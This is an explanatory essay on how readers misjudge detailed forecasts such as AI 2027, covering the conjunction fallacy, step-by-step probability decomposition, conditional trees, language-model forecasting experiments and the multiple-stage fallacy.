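# Debiasing readers of detailed forecasts: step-by-step probabilities, frequency formats, premortems and structured criticism

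## Why can a detailed story about the future seem more likely than it is?

Debiasing means trying to correct a systematic error in human judgment. For readers of detailed forecasts, the most important error is plausibility bias, the tendency to judge a story more probable because its details fit together. Psychologists have studied this bias for about fifty years, mostly using short descriptions of imaginary people and one-sentence forecasts.

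Forecasts about artificial intelligence can run much longer than that. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by a small nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research and races a Chinese rival towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The nonprofit wanted to be as concrete and quantitative as possible, and accepted that this meant showing one future out of many. Concreteness is useful because a critic can point to the exact month where the story goes wrong. But each added detail can make the story more convincing even though it can only lower the probability that the whole story is true.

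### The conjunction rule and Linda

The second half of that claim is a law of probability, the conjunction rule. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

The probability that two events both happen can never exceed the probability of either one, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which each happens. Marshall and Meins (2026) illustrate this with playing cards in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*. A standard deck holds two red queens, four queens and 26 red cards, so drawing a red queen is less likely than drawing a queen or drawing a red card. The rule holds whether or not the two events influence each other, but how much a detail lowers the story's probability depends on the rest of the story. A detail that is 90% likely given everything before it reduces the probability by a tenth, and one that is 50% likely halves it.

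People who accept the conjunction rule in the abstract often break it in practice. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda as a 31-year-old woman who was single, outspoken and very bright, and who, as a philosophy student, had cared about discrimination and gone on anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% of the students chose the second answer. This kind of mistake is called a conjunction error.

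Many people still made the error when Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule out the possibility that they read "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist", which would have meant the students made no mistake. When the first option described a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the movement, 57% of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller higher. When students were asked which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% bet on the feminist bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman also gave physicians a list of symptoms that a patient might have. On average, 91% of the physicians' rankings put a pair of symptoms above the less likely member of the pair, and 60 of the 62 who answered a follow-up question said they had not assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one. Training helped somewhat. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made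 the error on a version of the Linda problem that put both statements side by side.

Later studies have found the Linda effect again. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) repeated the problem in a survey of 2,058 Americans, each of whom saw only one version. On a six-point scale, the feminist bank teller averaged 3.38 and the plain bank teller 2.43. Wong, Cheng and Feldman also found the effect in a preregistered replication with 1,032 participants, though a second sketch, of a man called James, did not produce it. *Debating the conjunction fallacy* (Collins, 2019) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who considers the standard account of Linda all but proven. That is a fair judgement about whether the error exists, but it goes too far if it suggests that the error turns up everywhere. Tversky and Kahneman built their problems to provoke the error, and warned that their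 figures do not measure how common it is.

Forecasts show the same pattern. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that this would happen and that Russia would also invade Poland. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which suits very small numbers) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Students also gave a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people a higher probability when it was caused by an earthquake in California (3.1%) than when it could happen anywhere in North America for any reason (2.2%).

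Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. People usually read scenarios this way too. A reader of *AI 2027* sees the full story, with no bare statement of its outcome to compare it with. Tversky and Kahneman thought that testing each version on a separate group might give a more realistic picture of everyday reasoning than showing everyone both.

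### Why detail persuades

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people asked how probable a description is often answer an easier question, which is how well it fits. Feminism fits Linda, so adding it to the description improves the match even though it shrinks the set of women who qualify. Another group ranked the same statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each class, and their average ranking correlated at 0.98 with the average ranking by probability. When the researchers dropped the sketch and described Linda only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the rule.

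In stories about the future, details mostly fit together because one seems to cause another. Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55, and 58% wrongly chose the second option. When the age condition applied to a second, unrelated man instead, errors fell to 29%. The condition was just as demanding as before, but it no longer helped explain the heart attack.

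Adding a motive to an event can make it seem more likely, just as adding a cause can. Students read about a businessman under police investigation, and one group ranked "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police" as more likely than another group ranked "killed one of his employees". According to Tversky and Kahneman, a motive or cause has this effect when it explains the event reasonably well, seems fairly likely in itself, and would not have occurred to the reader unprompted. Good scenario writers supply causes that meet these conditions.

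They suggest that readers first consider how probable the effect is given the cause. A diplomatic break would seem quite likely if Russia did invade Poland, and that high probability then raises the estimate that both would happen. The heart-attack figures fit this account. Students estimated that 59% of men over 55 had had heart attacks. Those who had made the conjunction error estimated that 45% of all men were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. They were therefore not simply reporting the probability of a heart attack given age over 55, but they may well have started from it.

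In the essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky applied the lesson to predictions about technology by inviting readers to think of their favourite futurist and count the details in that person's predictions. The count is a useful warning, but details can also give a reader good reason to raise an estimate. A story about an earthquake causing a flood may remind a reader of a real way for a flood to happen, and that reader is right to think a flood more likely than before. The mistake is to judge an earthquake and a flood together more likely than a flood of any kind.

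### The exact path and the headline outcome

A reader who asks "how likely is this scenario?" may want the probability that its full sequence of events happens (the exact path) or the probability of its end result (the headline outcome), which other paths may also reach.

The two numbers can be very far apart. Take an invented scenario whose headline outcome is superintelligence by 2035. It has five steps, and each percentage assumes that the earlier steps have happened. An American company automates most of its AI research by 2028 (50%). China steals the resulting model (40%). The American government responds by taking control of the company (50%). The company drops its main safety tests to stay ahead (40%). Superintelligence arrives by 2030 (50%). Multiplying these gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02, or 2%. Now add the other ways of getting there, sorted so that none overlaps with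 another:

| Route to superintelligence by 2035 | Probability |
|---|---|
| All five steps happen as written | 2% |
| Automation by 2028 and the theft happen, but a later step goes differently | 6% |
| Automation happens by 2028, with no theft | 12% |
| No American company automates by 2028, but one gets there first later on | 15% |
| No American company automates by 2028, and a company elsewhere gets there first | 5% |
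| Any route | 40% |

The numbers are made up, but the same reasoning applies to other detailed forecasts. A reader absorbed in the story may give the exact path the 40% probability that belongs to the headline outcome. A sceptic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps, gets 2% and dismisses superintelligence by 2035 makes an equally large mistake in the other direction. An argument based on the Linda problem, such as the one the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made against *AI 2027*, applies only to the exact path, so the headline outcome needs a separate estimate.

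The essayist Gwern, in *Technology Forecasting*, argues that critics of new technology routinely find one step that looks hard and conclude that the goal is out of reach, when engineers can often replace the step or do without it. A critic of the Wright brothers could have said correctly that their methods would never reproduce the flight of a bird, without learning anything about whether people would fly. Each route that a forecaster leaves out lowers the estimated probability of reaching the goal. Gwern allows for exceptions, such as a goal that physics rules out or a step that every route requires.

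Tversky and Kahneman also point out that forecasting by scenario favours outcomes reached through a chain of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. So a reader of a story about superintelligence should also look for the many ways it might not arrive, even if each is unlikely.

A tabletop exercise based on *AI 2027* illustrates how many paths can lead to one result. According to its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project has run more than 30 rounds of the exercise, in which players act out the scenario from April 2027 onwards. Every round differs. Governments sometimes stay passive, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few rounds escalate to a world war, yet most rounds end with superintelligence. This is weak evidence about the real world, since each round begins after a company has built a superhuman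 programmer, and the people who designed the exercise also wrote the scenario.

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, published a scenario of AI progress up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a blogger who helped to write *AI 2027*, lists some of the earlier scenario's errors. The United States restricted chip exports in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as predicted, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years early, and an expected wave of AI propaganda did not appear. The exact sequence of events was therefore wrong well before 2026, but the blogger still found the broad outline a reasonable history of the period. This is only one case, and the blogger who chose and judged it had worked with Kokotajlo on the later scenario.

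Some people argue that an outcome can be nearly certain even when every path to it is obscure. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that gives the example of an ice cube dropped into hot water. Nobody can say where each molecule will be ten minutes later, but anyone can say that the cube will melt. The example shows that such predictions are possible. For ice, thermodynamics implies that practically every path ends in melting, but a forecaster who wants the same confidence about AI needs a separate argument that most paths lead to the same outcome.

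### What would count as an improvement

When a technique changes what a reader believes about a scenario, there are at least three ways to judge whether the change is an improvement, and they do not always give the same result.

The simplest test is to count conjunction errors. Many laboratory studies use it because it requires no knowledge of what will happen. But a reader can obey the conjunction rule and still be badly wrong. The Istanbul forecasters could have made their estimates consistent by cutting the one for invasion plus suspension below 0.14% or by raising the one for suspension alone above 0.47%, and the rule does not favour either correction. Results may also depend on the material. When Marshall and Meins had adults think aloud, conjunction errors became less common in judgments about people but not in a game with poker chips, where the players could have calculated the answer.

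Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. In an interview published by the Future of Life Institute, a guest said that if someone predicts 100 things with 90% confidence, about 90 should come true. The guest also noted this standard's weakness, that giving everything 50% makes good calibration easy.

Accuracy is how close each forecast came to what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If 50 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Another forecaster says 90% for each event that happens and 10% for each one that does not. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, because the events given a 90% chance happened every time,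 but scores 0.01 and is far more useful.

Measuring accuracy or calibration requires known outcomes, and calibration requires many of them. A single scenario about superintelligence has one headline outcome, which may be years away. Researchers therefore often measure whether readers became less confident, which is an improvement only if they were too confident to begin with. Suppose that events of a certain kind happen 40% of the time. A reader who gives them a 60% chance will have an average Brier score of 0.28, against 0.24 for one who says 40% (lower is better). A technique that lowers the first reader's estimate to 40% has worked. If it lowers the estimate to 20%, the score returns to 0.28, and at 10% it is 0.33, worse than before the reader had any help. Researchers who record only whether confidence fell cannot detect this over-correction.

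### The main techniques

In decomposition, a forecaster splits a forecast into steps, judges each one and combines the judgments by rule, usually by multiplying. A frequency format replaces "how probable?" with "how many out of 100 cases?". *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) found that this wording did not remove conjunction errors by itself. In a premortem, people assume that a plan or forecast has already failed and explain why. Considering the opposite means listing reasons why one's current judgment could be wrong, including, for a scenario, ways it could fail. In devil's advocacy, a group assigns someone to attack a proposal or judgment. In dialectical inquiry, the group sets the proposal against a full counter-proposal with opposite assumptions. In a red-team retelling, a critic rewrites the scenario from the same starting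 point to show where it could go differently.

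## Does multiplying step probabilities improve a forecast?

A reader who multiplies the probabilities of a story's steps cannot rate the full story as more likely than a shorter version of it, so multiplying rules out conjunction errors. Its effect on accuracy depends on the reader's estimates for each step, and experiments have had mixed results. Breaking a problem into parts greatly improves guesses about very large, unfamiliar quantities, such as the world's wheat harvest. There is less evidence about the probabilities of events, and the clearest success there came from taking a weighted average, not from multiplying steps.

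### The chain rule

The reader names the steps, judges how likely each one is if all the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies. For four steps,

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A,B) × P(D|A,B,C),

where the vertical bar means "given". This formula, the chain rule, is exact, so any error in the result comes from the reader's judgments.

Suppose a reader finishes a scenario and gives it a 45% chance of happening. The story has four steps. An AI company automates most of its programming (80%). Given that, its research speeds up several times over (70%). Given both, a rival country steals the system (60%). Given all three, the company's own government takes control of it (50%). Multiplying these probabilities step by step gives 80%, then 56%, 34% and 17%.

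The reader now has two contradictory answers, and the chain rule does not show which one to change. To keep 45%, the reader would need to give each step a probability of about 82%, but the four figures above average 65%. Some readers will decide that their step probabilities were too low. Others will realise that 45% was their estimate for the headline outcome and that they accept 17% for the exact path.

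Each step's probability should be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. A government takeover might look only 20% likely in general but 50% likely after a foreign theft. A reader who uses 20% gets 7% for the whole chain instead of 17%. Mistakes like this contribute to the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a long list of steps makes an estimate too low.

Multiplying step probabilities may help with plausibility bias in particular. If the Istanbul forecasters started from how likely a diplomatic break would be after an invasion of Poland, they would have had to estimate the probability of the invasion too. But multiplying doesn't help readers who find every step of a well-told story convincing, because if they give each of four steps 95%, they still end up at 81%.

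### When errors cancel and when they add up

The main theoretical case for decomposition is that an overestimate of one step can offset an underestimate of another. It also rests on the hope that people can judge each part better than the whole. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, warn that errors in the same direction don't cancel. If two factors are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). If one is 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the product is only 4% too low.

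In the four-step example, suppose the reader misjudges each step by about 10 percentage points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The product will typically be off by about 5 points, which is a third of its value but still better than a 10-point error in a single overall guess. Now suppose the reader is 10 points too low on every step. The correct probabilities are then 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, which multiply to 30%, so the reader's 17% is 13 points too low.

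More generally, let s be the typical percentage error in each of n steps, and ρ the correlation between the errors in any two of them. For fairly small errors, the typical percentage error in the product is about

s × √(n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

With four steps, this is 2s if the errors are unrelated, 3.2s if ρ is 0.5, and 4s if the reader makes the same error every time. So multiplying four steps beats a direct estimate only if the reader's percentage error on each step is less than about a half, a third or a quarter, respectively, of the error in the direct estimate. This is hard to achieve for a scenario, because one general attitude (say, that AI progress always disappoints) can affect the reader's judgment of every step.

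Forecasters can also split a question without building a chain. They pick a related event E, judge the outcome T with and without it, and take a weighted average:

P(T) = P(E) × P(T|E) + P(not E) × P(T|not E).

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, used a measurement model from psychology to study the random error in probabilities that people reach by decomposition. They derived how this error depends on the component judgments and compared it with the error in probabilities that people estimate directly.

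Suppose that E has a 50% chance and that every judgment has an independent random error of about 10 points. If T is 60% likely with E and 40% likely without it, the weighted average will typically be off by about 7 points, compared with about 10 for a direct estimate of T. If T is 90% likely with E and 10% likely without it, the typical error rises to about 11 points, because an error in the probability of E now affects the answer much more.

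All of this concerns random error. Averaging makes a person's answers more consistent, but it doesn't remove errors the person makes every time, such as plausibility bias.

### Experiments with unknown quantities

In the early experiments, people estimated quantities that the researchers could look up. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, randomly divided 151 business-school students into two groups. One group answered questions directly, such as how many students dropped out of American high schools in 1969. For that question, the other group estimated the population, the percentage of people in school, the percentage of those who were in high school, and the percentage of those who dropped out. Multiplying these estimates is the same arithmetic as the chain rule, apart from the population figure at the start.

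The researchers measured error as a ratio, so an answer five times too high and one five times too low both scored 5. They made 13 comparisons across five quantities and three sets of students. Decomposition significantly reduced the median error in nine of them and increased it in one. It helped most when students knew least about the quantity. In one set of students, direct estimates of American tobacco production were off by a median factor of 103, and decomposed estimates by a factor of 2.1. Decomposition made almost no difference for the number of American families, which students could guess directly to within a factor of about 1.4.

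The researchers had written the steps themselves. In a side test, 11 students who broke down two problems on their own did worse than 11 who received ready-made steps, though the difference was not statistically significant.

MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that decomposition helps only with very large and uncertain numbers. They tested this on 280 people, who made 1,078 estimates of ten quantities. The table gives the average factor by which the estimates were off, so 1 would be a perfect estimate.

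| Quantity | Direct estimate | Decomposed estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
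| Area of the US in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |

Decomposition improved estimates of all five quantities for which direct guesses were off by a factor of more than 15. It worsened estimates of four of the other five, although only the worsening for Argentine immigrants was statistically significant by itself. People disagreed about each component of that question as widely as about the total, so the components were no easier to estimate.

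MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the six largest quantities as roughly 20-fold, but that figure is the median difference between error ratios. Dividing one ratio by the other gives a median improvement closer to fourfold, which is still large for a few minutes of extra work.

Decomposition probably doesn't help a reader who says 45% where 17% would be right. That reader is off by a factor of less than three, which puts the problem in the upper half of the table, where splitting the question mostly did harm. Very small probabilities may be different. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that the chance of an American dying of botulism next year, which they put at 1 in 100 million, could also count as an extreme number. Decomposition might therefore be more useful to someone who cannot tell a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe from a one-in-a-million one.

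The same experiment measured confidence. People who answered directly expected 38.9% of their estimates to fall within 10% of the truth, and 10.9% did. With decomposed questions, people expected 32.6% to, and 9.0% did. The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed from 28 points to under 24 only because confidence fell, since accuracy by this strict measure also fell slightly.

Working through the parts may have made the problems feel harder. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) asked about difficulty more directly in a study of how decomposition affects the probability distributions people give for unknown quantities. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, participants in that study found the components easier to estimate than the total. This meets one of the conditions for decomposition only if people are also more accurate on the parts they find easier.

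MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, draws on these findings to recommend that forecasters decompose a problem only when they can judge the components more accurately or more confidently than the target. It also advises them to watch for correlated errors, to which multiplication is especially sensitive, and to break the same problem down in several ways and reconcile the answers. For a scenario, this might mean dividing the story once by date and once by its main actors' decisions.

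### Experiments with event probabilities

Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), tested decomposition on probabilities instead of quantities. In two experiments, graduate business students gave probabilities for the answers to 32 general-knowledge questions, either directly or by way of a related event. For the indirect method, the researchers combined the component judgments mathematically. The decomposed probabilities were more consistent when students repeated the questionnaire, and more accurate on a quadratic score, a measure in the same family as the Brier score.

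This is the best experimental support for decomposing probabilities, but it comes from weighted averages. The researchers say the calculation improved the probabilities by reducing random error and making them less extreme. A weighted average of two conditional probabilities always lies between them, so it pulls an overconfident 95% back towards the middle. Each further step in a chain of multiplied probabilities instead pushes the answer towards zero. If the students improved because their answers became more moderate, the result is weak evidence on whether a reader should multiply ten steps of a story.

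General-knowledge questions also differ from forecasts because their answers already exist. People misjudge them mainly by misremembering or guessing badly, whereas someone judging whether a government will nationalise an AI company in 2028 has to imagine something nobody has seen.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, has applied the weighted-average form of decomposition to AI risk. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) began with the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions. Each interviewee named events that would substantially change their answer and had at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases given an earlier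 event in the tree. The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions.

Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if it happened and if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance, and puts extinction at 5% if it happens and 0.5% if it doesn't. The overall estimate is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1.4%. A chain would count only the first branch and give 1%. Because a tree also counts the branch where the event doesn't happen, it can be used to estimate a headline outcome as well as an exact path. However, spelling out more branches can make an outcome seem likelier, as support theory predicts.

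The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects to change their mind once the answer is known. An event that would greatly change the forecast but almost certainly won't happen scores low. They compared questions from the interviews with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions that will resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times more informative (p = 0.025). The top-scoring question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. A well-known bet on whether a computer would pass a version of the Turing test was far less informative.

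This supports using conditional trees to find which steps deserve attention, but it doesn't show that they make forecasts more accurate, because value of information depends entirely on what forecasters say they would believe. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking, as questions resolve in 2030, whether forecasters change their minds as predicted. They also note that few people took part and that these people made difficult conditional forecasts very quickly.

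A reader of a published scenario has an easier start, because the author has already supplied a sequence of events. The essay *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking another person's decomposition and filling in one's own probabilities, since correcting a flawed model is much easier than building one. But the reader then inherits the scenario author's choice of steps.

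### Language models as forecasters

Because language models can answer hundreds of forecasting questions cheaply, researchers have used them to test decomposition on future events. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four models 100 yes-or-no questions about events in December 2024, after the models' training data ended, and compared a plain request for a probability with 37 other prompts.

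Asking the models to break the event down made their average Brier score 0.007 worse, and asking for a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from simpler parts, made it 0.008 worse. Asking them to divide the forecast by time improved the score by 0.008. None of these differences was statistically significant. A prompt for Bayesian reasoning, updating a starting probability as evidence comes in, made the score significantly worse, by 0.03.

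The more elaborate prompts also moved the models' forecasts further from 50%, without making them more accurate on these questions. The average distance from 50% was 13.4 percentage points with the plain request, 16.7 with event decomposition and 19.9 with Bayesian reasoning. The models date from 2024 and are well behind current ones, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

A later experiment with newer models had a better result. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, randomly sampled 500 forecasting questions from a larger set. For each question, an AI agent wrote three to five relevant subquestions. GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions, and Gemini 3 Pro read the results before forecasting the main question. With subquestions, the Brier score fell from 0.141 to 0.132. When the researchers repeatedly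 resampled the questions to test how stable the gain was, the forecasts with subquestions scored better in 94.4% of the resamples.

The whole improvement came from better calibration, with calibration error falling from 0.026 to 0.008. The model became slightly worse at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not (its score fell from 0.091 to 0.083, where higher is better). Models in this study generally overpredicted, with average forecasts between 37% and 42% when 29% of the events happened.

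Two features of the design make it hard to credit decomposition. Gemini treated the smaller forecasts as background reading, with no rule for multiplying or averaging them. It also had more research to draw on, most of it two days newer. A fair test would add the same amount of research to the control forecasts without dividing the question.

Naming the right steps may be the hardest part. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict which factual questions would divide their own forecasts. The researchers then generated many forecasts for each of 59 college basketball games and 15 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and recorded where the forecasts disagreed. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one model predicted that free throws might be decisive, but its forecasts differed over matters such as how many turnovers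 Iowa State had forced in an earlier game.

To compare the two lists, Reber and colleagues grouped questions that meant the same thing and counted the groups that contained items from both. The overlap was smaller than when they shuffled the labels "predicted" and "actual" at random. A shuffle shows how much overlap to expect if both lists had come from a single pool, so the result means that the models' predictions differed systematically from the actual list. It does not mean that the models would have done better by naming factors at random. In the Metaculus part, they saw only the wording of the question, while the forecasts drew on web searches. But in the basketball part, they had read every scouting report that the forecasts used, and the mismatch remained.

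The point on which forecasts disagree may not decide the event, and people may describe their own reasoning more accurately than these models did. Even so, a reader who lists a story's steps from memory may focus mostly on the vivid ones. A dull assumption that the story never mentions, such as a steady supply of electricity, can matter more than any of them.

### Forecasters who had read a long report

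No one in these experiments read a story about the future before giving estimates. The students answered short questions, and the superforecasters who rated the conditional-tree questions worked from a list of possible events. In the closest case, superforecasters reviewed Joe Carlsmith's long report on whether AI systems that seek power could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Carlsmith describes the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

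Carlsmith had divided the argument into six premises, each conditional on the ones before, and had reached about 5%. The superforecasters' median estimates were 80% that the relevant AI systems would be feasible, 90% that there would be strong incentives to build them, and 58% that aligning them would be difficult. Their medians for the other three premises were 25% that failures would cause at least a trillion dollars of damage, 5% that these failures would grow into the disempowerment of humanity, and 40% that this would be an existential catastrophe. The first four estimates multiply to about 10%, the first five to 0.5%, and all six to 0.2%. When the same group was asked for the probability that all six premises were true, the median was 1%, five times the product of the separate estimates.

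Part of that gap may come from the way medians combine. For example, three forecasters might judge two steps. The first gives 90% and 20%, the second 20% and 90%, and the third 20% and 20%. The median for each step is 20%, and multiplying the medians gives 4%. But multiplying each forecaster's two probabilities gives 18%, 18% and 4%, which have a median of 18%. A group that wants to use the chain rule should therefore multiply each person's step probabilities before combining the results.

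The choice of steps may also have affected the answers. In separate questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people across most tasks) by 2070, half the probability they had given Carlsmith's first premise. The two figures are compatible because the definitions differ, but Carlsmith leaves open whether that difference justifies so large a gap.

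Nobody can yet say whether 0.2% or 1% was the better forecast. The exercise also can't show whether multiplying step probabilities makes a story less persuasive, because Carlsmith's report is an argument that already lists its premises one by one. A reader of *AI 2027* would first have to extract the steps from a coherent narrative.

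## When does multiplying steps make an estimate too low?

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives too low an estimate when the forecaster underestimates those probabilities, or when the outcome can happen without the steps. In 2016 Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy. He had earlier called it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", because people can commit it while trying to avoid conjunction errors. He advised people to stop making estimates this way, but several people who use the method think that goes too far.

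### Six stages for Donald Trump

Yudkowsky's main example was an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver about Trump's chances of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to survive: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame at the party convention. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1 in 64, or about 2%.

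By late March 2016, Trump, who went on to win the nomination, had survived four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would survive the other two, while prediction markets put it at about 74%. That price is roughly consistent with a 90% chance of winning enough delegates and then an 80% chance at the convention. Yudkowsky notes that those two numbers would have sounded overconfident without a market price to support them.

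One surprise is weak evidence that an estimate was too low, since events with a 2% chance should happen once in 50 times. The traders also knew how comfortably Trump had survived, whereas Silver's 25% also had to include cases where he barely survived. But *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016) found a problem that does not depend on who won. The Republican race began with 17 candidates, who all faced similar hurdles. If each had a 1 in 64 chance, their chances would add up to 27%, although one of them was almost certain to win. Equal chances would have given each candidate 6%, and Trump was ahead in the polls.

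Silver later called the early forecasts overconfident and blamed the lack of a statistical model, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER: Why I 'screwed up' on Donald Trump*. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) quotes the later estimates of 5% in September, 6% in November and 12% to 13% in early January. Nobody had voted by then, so at most two stages were over, and a 50% chance at each remaining stage would have given at most 6%. Silver had apparently already stopped believing in 50% per stage.

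### Where the estimate goes wrong

Yudkowsky attributes these low estimates mainly to the use of unconditional probabilities. Silver certainly knew that the probability of each later stage should assume success in the earlier ones, but it is harder to imagine how much one would have learned by then.

Suppose a candidate has a 20% chance of being a strong campaigner, who passes each stage with 90% probability, and an 80% chance of being a weak one, who passes each with 40%. Before the first stage, the chance of passing any given stage is 50% (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4), and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But each stage the candidate survives is evidence of strength, so the correct conditional probabilities rise from 50% to 58%, 68%, 77%, 83% and 87%. Their product is 11%, about seven times as high. After four stages, the chance of surviving the last two is 72%, close to the traders' estimate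 for Trump. These numbers are invented, but they show how 50% can be a fair estimate for each stage alone and still give a product that is far too low. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam add that early wins can also give a candidate momentum, which makes later wins more likely.

Many people also avoid probabilities near 100%, which makes the overall estimate too low by a larger factor with each added step. The table shows the effect when each step's true conditional probability is 90% and a cautious forecaster says 80%.

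| Number of steps | Each step 90% | Each step 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% |
| 3 | 73% | 51% |
| 6 | 53% | 26% |
| 10 | 35% | 11% |
| 20 | 12% | 1% |

A forecaster who never gives any step a probability above c cannot reach a combined probability above cⁿ for n steps, however strong the evidence. For ten steps to have an even chance of all happening, their probabilities must average about 93%. Yudkowsky thinks people who have read about overconfidence are especially likely to set these probabilities too low, because they have learned to distrust a figure like 90%. He adds that a sceptic who wants a low estimate will be tempted to list more steps.

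The remaining fault, which affects only estimates of the headline outcome, is to ignore other routes to it. Take three steps, A, B and C, that together guarantee an outcome O. Sorting the alternatives by which step fails first keeps them from overlapping:

P(O) = P(A and B and C)
+ P(not A) × P(O|not A)
+ P(A and not B) × P(O|A and not B)
+ P(A and B and not C) × P(O|A and B and not C).

If steps A, B and C each have a 70% chance given that the earlier ones happen, the chance of all three is 34%. Suppose the outcome still has a 10% chance if A fails, 20% if B is the first to fail and 40% if C is. These other routes add about 3, 4 and 6 percentage points, so the outcome's total chance is 47%.

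Yudkowsky did not think this fault mattered much in Silver's case, but Arbital's article counts it, because Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention. One could equally say that the endgame had a conditional probability near 100% for a candidate with that many delegates, and 50% was too low in either case.

### What defenders of the method say

A long list of steps is not an error in itself, because the chain rule is exact. Commenters under a repost of Yudkowsky's argument complained that the word "fallacy" lets critics dismiss an estimate just for having stages, without saying which number is wrong. One commenter quoted a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, who recalled that its top forecasters used staged estimates all the time.

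Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman on cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Yudkowsky called it "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that every probability in the post was conditional, as a footnote had said. For instance, Kaufman had thought simulating a revived brain was unlikely to be too expensive, because a world that had reached that stage would probably have very cheap computers. Kaufman had also looked for other routes to revival and found none nearly as likely. The charge of motivated scepticism also seemed unfair, because Kaufman had set a threshold in advance and would have signed up for cryonics if the result had passed it.

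Kaufman accepted that it is hard to absorb a surprise one has only imagined. A commenter on the repost explained why. Kaufman's figures gave roughly a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, and that reason would change nearly all the later probabilities. With about 30 steps, nobody can work through every such reason.

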